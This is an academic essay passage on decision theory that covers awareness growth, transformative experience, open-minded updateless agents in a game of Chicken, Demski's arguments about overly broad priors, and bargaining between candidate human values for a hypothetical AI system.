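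A designer could try to prevent this by giving the agent a utility function on all histories, as in AIXI. Suppose the function gives both halves of A the value 0. An agent that takes the function as final is certain that u₁ equals u₂, so one of the theorem's conditions fails and refining A has no value for it. If the designer never thought of the two halves, the agent inherits the oversight and has no reason to look for it. London and Mohseni recommend that agents treat their acts and utilities as provisional hypotheses, but an agent can have a complete prior without doing so.

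In London and Mohseni's model, a bounded agent's utility function is the unbounded agent's function, restricted to the propositions that the bounded agent has thought of. The two halves of A already have values in the unbounded agent's function, so the distinction mattered before the job-seeker drew it. On another view, people partly create their values by reflecting, and until the job-seeker has thought about night work there is no fact about how much she minds it. The theorem holds on both views, because its proof only compares averages with maxima. On the first view, the gain of 1 comes from finding out which half was better for her all along. On the second, she is better off by a standard that she has only just acquired, so the distinction does start to matter when she draws it. The formal model gives no reason to prefer either view.

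### Experiences that teach people what they value

Thinking harder may sometimes not be enough to find out how much one values something. L. A. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, starts from Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a brilliant neuroscientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Until she sees something red, she doesn't know what seeing red is like. Paul adds that she also doesn't know whether it will delight or frighten her, so she can't value leaving the room based on what it will be like. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative. An experience is personally transformative if it radically changes what it is like to be the person, perhaps by replacing her core preferences.

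Paul argues that having a first child is usually both epistemically and personally transformative, and that people therefore can't rationally choose to become parents, or to remain childless, by imagining what parenthood would be like for them. The argument assumes that a prospective parent can list the relevant outcomes in enough detail but doesn't know their values.

Steele and Stefánsson propose to understand such experiences as awareness growth. They conclude that a prospective parent doesn't know what the possible experiences are. She may discover a kind of tiredness that still lets her function reasonably well, or realise that her child's sociability affects how much she enjoys spending time with other people as a parent. They reach this conclusion because merely not knowing which of several experiences she will have is ordinary uncertainty, which decision theory was made for, and being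 unable to give precise probabilities doesn't seem unusual enough to explain what is special about such experiences either.

Unlike Paul, they think she can still choose rationally. She should ask how someone exactly like herself, but more aware, would value parenthood. If she thinks that person would value it at 10 with probability 0.7 and at −5 with probability 0.3, she should value it now at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5. The formula assumes that she expects her awareness to grow without changing her in any other way, and that her probabilities for the events themselves will stay the same.

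In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) similarly argue that people can often estimate how desirable a new experience will be from its resemblance to familiar ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes their example of a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience that they can't describe, so it seems rational to look. Paul replies that a person who relies on such testimony isn't choosing on the basis of what the experience will be like, and isn't assigning its value herself. That seems correct as an objection to how the person chooses, but her estimate of the value may still be accurate.

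Some new experiences don't require any of this. Ongchoco, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge*, point out that someone who knows avocados, raspberries and milkshakes can work out what an avocado-raspberry milkshake tastes like. They model a new kind of experience as a change in the set of observations an agent can receive. They count it as transformative if the agent's old policy gives little or no help in learning a new one. In their simulations, an agent that had learned to navigate a flat world moved either to a larger flat world, where its knowledge was still useful, or to a three-dimensional one, where it had to learn almost from scratch.

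For an agent with a universal prior, a new sense could arrive as new patterns in its existing percept symbols, which the prior would already cover. If the new sense needed symbols outside the alphabet, the agent would be in the same position as Nora with the third button. But Ongchoco and colleagues take the rewards as given. Their agent learns how to reach them in a world it sees differently, and doesn't have to find out what it values.

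### Facts, finer parts and new values

Becoming a parent can teach someone facts, show her finer distinctions within something she already valued, and give her new values. These changes often happen together, so they are easy to confuse, but a universal prior contributes something different to each.

If the job-seeker doesn't know whether a post involves night work, the prior gives her a probability that it does. She can also compute whatever follows from what she has already observed. To learn the rest, she has to read the contract. She can then use her existing utility function to decide what to do with the information.

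Seeing that something one values has finer parts can be largely a matter of computation, as defenders of the limited-computation view would expect. Suppose the arborist's utility is the number of new trees, and the orange has ten seeds, each with a 20% chance of growing into a tree. Taking all the seeds is worth 2, taking half of everything is worth 1, and taking only the rind is worth 0. She could have calculated these values before she thought of dividing the orange that way. But the calculation uses her utility function as well as her forecasts, so a baker with the same prior would get 0 for the seeds. And if the job-seeker values only "forty hours of work", with no underlying concern for sleep or health, those values provide no basis for calculating separate values for day and night.

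New values are a harder case, which London and Mohseni exclude because they model only how an agent makes its existing commitments more precise. The encyclopedia recounts Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune and expects that he may lose his ideals by then. He asks his wife to regard him as no longer existing if that happens. Suppose that giving the fortune away is worth 10 by his present values and −10 by the values he would have without his ideals. A good enough prior could assign a 90% chance to his losing them, and could even predict in detail what he would care about afterwards.

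He still has to decide how much those later values should count. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, describes Pettigrew's proposal that a person should add up the utilities of his present and possible future selves, with a weight for each. If the present self has weight w and the later self has 1 − w, giving the fortune away is worth

10w + (1 − w)(0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10) = 10w − 8(1 − w),

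which is positive when w is above 4/9. Randell doubts that one can always put the selves' utilities on a suitable scale, because the usual method infers them from the gambles a person would accept, and for something like mountaineering the risk is part of what makes it valuable.

On Steele and Stefánsson's view, he should defer only to later selves who are more enlightened than he is now. By his present standards, a rich man without ideals isn't more enlightened, so w is 1 and he should give the fortune away. But the rich man would probably say that he had grown up. Both could accept the 90% forecast, but it doesn't determine w for either of them.

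## What should an agent committed to a policy do when it discovers an option or a distinction?

The young Russian asks his wife to hold him to his ideals because he doesn't trust his later self to keep them. An updateless agent would keep to its policy without such help, but this becomes a weakness if it was unaware of a relevant option or distinction when it chose the policy.

Alice has committed to daring in a game of Chicken, no matter what happens. The other driver dares anyway, and it occurs to Alice for the first time that some drivers are reckless (or "crazy", as Macé and colleagues call them) and dare no matter what they predict.

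A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its plan, so a closed-minded Alice dares. An open-minded Alice acts on the prior she should have had at the outset. If that prior assigns probability p to reckless drivers, always daring is worth −10p and swerving when the other driver dares is worth −1. She therefore keeps daring if p is below 1/10 and swerves if it is above.

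This differs from updating on the car in front of her, which would make her swerve whatever p is.

| Alice | When the other driver dares | Expected utility if p = 0.07 | Expected utility if p = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Updates | swerves | −1 | −1 |
| Closed-minded | dares | −0.7 | −2 |
| Open-minded | dares if p = 0.07, swerves if p = 0.2 | −0.7 | −1 |

At p = 0.07, the open-minded Alice crashes into a driver who is clearly not going to turn. She accepts this because the same policy gives her 0 instead of −1 against the other 93% of drivers.

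The definition doesn't determine p. Macé and colleagues suggest that an agent could have principles for assigning a prior to any set of possibilities, and reapply them whenever the set grows. If Alice divided probability evenly between the two kinds of driver, p would be 1/2 and she would swerve. They call this example unrealistic, and suggest that she might instead consider how evolution could have shaped the other drivers, perhaps giving some of them a preference for crashing. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine p either, because it leaves the probability of a new possibility open.

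A complete prior for this game would need slightly different hypotheses from AIXI's, because the other driver reacts to Alice's whole policy, not just her past moves. But if her prior covers every computable driver of this kind, it makes no difference whether she is closed-minded or open-minded about drivers.

### Rivals who supply the new idea

In the formal version of the game, Alice thinks of reckless drivers only if she sees a driver dare. After seeing this, she may or may not think of them, and her policy has to specify a response to each case. A record of moves and percepts alone wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because they differ only in what she is aware of.

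The ordinary driver predicts Alice's whole policy, including what she will do once her awareness has grown. If p is 0.2, she will swerve after thinking of reckless drivers. He then dares because daring will make her think of them, and she swerves although he isn't reckless. Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if some kind of rival does best by making the agent aware of something, and the agent's new policy does worse against that rival than its old one would have. Alice's new policy gets −1 against the ordinary driver, and her old one would have got 0.

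They define two kinds of open-minded agent. The *ex-ante optimal* agent always follows the best policy under the revised prior. The *unexploitable* agent does the same unless this would let a rival exploit it, in which case it keeps to a policy that was acceptable before its awareness grew. At p = 0.2, an unexploitable Alice therefore continues to dare. Compared with swerving, daring gains her 1 against the 80% of drivers who predict her and loses her 9 against the other 20%, so she is worse off by 1 in expectation (0.8 − 1.8). No policy in this game is both unexploitable and optimal under the revised prior.

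Macé and colleagues prefer the ex-ante optimal version. They argue that if Alice endorses her revised prior and won't accept a policy that does worse under it, she has to accept that rivals will sometimes exploit her.

But this may seem to give up what Alice gained by being updateless. A rival who knows she is open-minded could adopt an outrageous policy, let her find out, and wait for her to conclude that she should have planned for rivals like him. If everyone expects others to give way like this, everyone will hurry to commit first. Macé and colleagues began their work out of concern about such commitment races.

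A defender can reply that Alice is no worse off for discovering this late than if she had been fully aware from the start. If she had thought of reckless drivers before the game and given them a probability of 0.2, she would have planned to swerve, and the ordinary driver would still have dared. Rivals can gain only by drawing her attention to possibilities she would have wanted to consider anyway.

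This reply seems right for an agent whose p doesn't depend on how it came to think of the possibility, but real agents may find that hard to achieve. Suppose Alice would have settled on 0.07 if she had thought about reckless drivers at home, but settles on 0.2 when she sees a car speeding towards her. She then swerves, and every driver who can predict this has a reason to dare. By the prior she would have chosen at home, this lowers her expected utility from −0.7 to −1. An open-minded agent has to separate thinking of a possibility from receiving evidence for it, although a single event often brings the possibility to mind and provides evidence for it.

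### A missing action

Macé and colleagues consider only a missing hypothesis, but their example extends to a missing action. Suppose that Alice's car has a brake pedal she has never thought of using, and that braking is worth −0.5 to her whenever the other driver dares. Suppose also that an ordinary driver dares if he foresees that she will brake.

| Alice's response when the other driver dares | Against an ordinary driver | Against a reckless driver | Expected utility | If p = 0.07 |
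| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −10p | −0.7 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Brake | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Daring is the best response until p reaches 1/10 without the brake, or 1/20 with it. At p = 0.07, discovering the brake therefore changes Alice's best policy from daring to braking, although she was already aware of both kinds of driver and neither probability has changed. A closed-minded Alice keeps daring and loses 0.2 in expectation.

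Open-minded updatelessness can handle this case. Each time its awareness grows, the agent follows the best policy available to it, judged from the outset. A policy is available if it is consistent with everything the agent has already done. Noticing the pedal adds policies to the comparison even if the prior stays the same. But if Alice has been accelerating for three seconds when she notices it, she can choose only among policies that begin with those three seconds of acceleration.

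A rival can also exploit Alice's discovery of an action, even if her prior over drivers is complete. At p = 0.07, an ordinary driver who knows that Alice has overlooked the pedal would benefit from telling her about it. She would then brake instead of daring, which would let him dare, and her payoff against him would fall from 0 to −0.5. By her own prior, she is still better off with the pedal, because she gains more from avoiding crashes with the 7% of drivers who are reckless than she loses to the rest.

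The numbers depend on how ordinary drivers respond to the new policy. If they swerved when they foresaw that she would brake, the braking policy would be worth −0.5p and would beat always daring at every positive p. An ideal agent could work this out before the game if braking were a sequence of its existing basic moves and its prior covered reactions to whole policies. If the pedal required a new symbol, someone would have to extend the prior. For an updateless agent, the extension would also have to describe how drivers would have reacted if the agent had planned to brake from the start. According to London and Mohseni, Halpern and Rêgo argued in a series of papers that the standard models of games need additions to represent players who overlook some of their own actions.

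A discovery can also rule out a planned action. In a footnote, Macé and colleagues give the example of a board-game player who learns halfway through a game that her intended move is illegal. A closed-minded agent would then have no instructions to follow. Macé and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, because the agent could be open-minded in such cases or follow the policy closest to its original plan.

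However, the closest fit may not be obvious. Suppose a safety system prevents Alice from accelerating towards another car. Braking resembles daring in that she stays in her lane, but its effect on the ordinary driver is closer to that of swerving, since both lead him to dare. This problem arises for actions described in everyday terms. An agent that chooses among basic moves can always output the same symbols, and in its prior, the safety system is a fact about what those symbols do.

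### Whose utility judges the policy?

A new distinction can change the best policy in the same way. Suppose there is no brake and Alice has always valued every crash at −10. Then she realizes that some cars have children in them, and that she values a crash with one of those at −30. Her prior already covered the children, and she has no new move. If half of the reckless drivers have children with them, a crash is worth −20 on average and always daring is worth −20p. Her best policy again changes at p = 1/20, and at p = 0.07 she should now swerve, because daring is worth −1.4 and swerving is worth −1.

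If Alice thinks she would have given −30 at the outset if anyone had asked her about children, she can treat the old value as an oversight. The open-minded rule then extends naturally from the prior she should have had to the utilities she should have had. Value refinement describes this kind of change, in which someone makes an existing commitment more precise.

But people's values can change as well as become more precise. Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021) describes someone who valued a life of action when younger and now values intellectual pursuits more. Suppose that at twenty she committed to joining any expedition that would take her. At forty-five she can join an expedition or work in a library, and she much prefers the library. With a good enough prior, she could have predicted at twenty both the choice and her change of mind. She overlooked nothing, but it is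 unclear which utility function we should now use to evaluate her policy.

She could use the values she had at twenty. Her new values would then never count, and she would be open-minded only about her beliefs. If she uses her present values instead, she combines the beliefs of a twenty-year-old with the values of someone much older, although she never held the two together. This is even odder for an agent with a universal prior, which starts before it has observed anything. At that point the agent did not know who or where it was, and it may not have known what it cared about either.

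From the earlier standpoint, she could instead choose a policy that takes her later utility function as an input. To compare such policies, she would have to add up the utilities of all the people she might become, and there is no agreed scale for doing so. She could avoid this problem by going back to her earlier preferences as well as her earlier beliefs, and including preferences about how her values should develop. At twenty she might have approved of values she would acquire through years of reading, and rejected values that someone would talk her into for money. Those earlier preferences could then determine which utility function she should use now, just as the earlier standpoint already determines how she should act. But if she has since changed her mind about which influences are good, the same question arises about those preferences.

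Updateless decision theory originally avoided this by assuming that the agent has a single utility function throughout. Macé and colleagues leave open whether agents should be open-minded about their values, and refer the reader to discussions of ontological shifts. They think an open-minded agent might deliberately become closed-minded if it expected staying open-minded to lead it to preferences it doesn't currently endorse, if open-mindedness took too much computation, or if other agents could predict a fixed policy more easily.

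Exploitation is also harder to defend when it works through someone's values. At p = 0.07, an ordinary driver gains by getting Alice to think about children in cars, because she will then swerve. If she would always have wanted to consider them, he has only reminded her of something she cares about. But if he has given her a new aversion that she would have rejected at the outset, the defence that worked for hypotheses fails, because there is no evidence that the earlier Alice would have wanted this change.

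### A prior that is too broad

With a universal prior, Alice would have considered the possibility of reckless drivers. However, *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) argues that such a broad prior can prevent an agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) from learning how to act in the world it is actually in.

The argument starts from a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. A policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. An updateless agent therefore pays even after seeing tails, while an agent that updates sees no reason to pay.

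Now suppose that the agent's prior also includes a world of lizards who approve of updating, and who give a reward of R dollars to any agent whose policy is to refuse Omega on Earth. If this world has probability ε, paying Omega is worth (1 − ε) × 4,950 and refusing is worth εR. An updateless agent refuses if

R > 4,950 × (1 − ε)/ε.

A reward above $4,950 is enough at ε = 1/2, but at ε = one in a million it has to exceed about $4.95 billion. An agent that updated would soon be practically certain that it was on Earth, and the lizards would stop affecting its choices. An updateless agent would still use the original ε, even after a thousand years on Earth without seeing a lizard.

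A universal prior contains a vast number of such worlds. Some reward the opposite behaviour, which cancels part of the effect, but there is no reason to expect the cancellation to be exact. A limit on how much utility any world can offer would also reduce the effect by ruling out the largest rewards. The problem may therefore be less common than the lizard example suggests, though it is hard to say how much less.

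Demski imagines an interlocutor who replies that an updateless agent departs from what is best in its own branch only when it has a good reason, namely that the policy does better over all the worlds the agent considers possible. A rule that makes the agent learn would require it to ignore that reason. Demski agrees that updatelessness is optimal for someone who trusts the prior, but answers that "'Prior reason' is not the same as 'good reason'". The interlocutor objects that an agent has to trust its own prior, which is the most accurate description of reality it can give. Demski responds that people can expect their later beliefs to be more accurate than their present ones without knowing what those beliefs will be.

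The reply seems especially weak for a universal prior, because ε depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. The lizard world may have a probability of one in a thousand on one machine and one in a billion on another. Evidence normally makes such differences matter less, since agents using either machine would learn that they live on Earth. But the difference is permanent for an updateless agent, and an arbitrary choice of machine does not seem like a good basis for refusing Omega.

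Demski considers a compromise called Eventual Learning, in which the agent is updateless relative to beliefs it held some time ago, and the date of those beliefs keeps moving forward. Suppose the agent always uses its beliefs from 52 weeks earlier, or its original prior during the first year. If Omega asks for $100 every week because of the same coin toss, the agent pays 52 times and then stops, whereas a fully updateless agent would pay forever. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent using Eventual Learning keeps paying, because the beliefs it uses never include the latest toss. Demski doesn't endorse Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality and uses it mainly to show how an updateless agent can fail to learn.

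The interlocutor also argues that an agent that updates has an incentive to turn itself into one that doesn't. In 2024 Demski answered that no theorem showed that updateless agents would keep their own decision theory either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic results of this kind for several versions of updateless decision theory. These results strengthen the case for updatelessness somewhat, but the prior still includes the lizards.

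### Bargaining between values

The same difficulty arises when an agent has to learn what it should value. In *Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025), the designers of a powerful AI system know that people value either puppies or rainbows and think the two are equally likely. The system will soon find out which one people value. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Everything else is worth 0.

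If people care only about their own world, the updateless policy is to make whatever they turn out to value. But they might also care about what happens in the world where people value the other thing. The essay calls such values "nosy neighbours".

| Policy | Expected utility if people care only about their own world | Expected utility if they care equally about both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
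| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the last column, always making rainbows is worth ½ × (100 + 100) = 100. An updateless system therefore makes rainbows even after learning that people value puppies.

Demski proposes treating the two hypotheses about values as parties to a bargain. If they can't agree, the system does what an updating agent would do, which here means making what people value. This fallback is worth 90 by the puppy values and 100 by the rainbow values. The system then looks for the policy that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the fallback. Always making rainbows would lower the puppy side from 90 to 0, so the method rules it out. In this example one side can gain only if the other loses, so the system stays with the fallback. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would also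 find the fallback acceptable if it raised the probability of the puppy values from 1/2 to 10/19 (about 0.53). Demski calls such an adjusted prior "fair", as opposed to "honest".

A commenter on the essay thought that always making rainbows was right, since both sets of values apply equally to both worlds and rainbows are easier to make. Demski agreed, provided the even odds describe what people care about. If the odds instead express uncertainty about people's true values, a system that always makes rainbows has a 50% chance of completely ignoring those values, which it could have avoided. They agreed on every probability but disagreed about which utility function to use to evaluate the policy.

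The method also needs a list of the values that people might have, so it can't account for one that nobody has thought of. A complete list wouldn't help, because it would contain the exact opposite of every utility function. As Demski acknowledges, any policy that improved on the fallback by one utility function would then be worse than the fallback by the opposite one.
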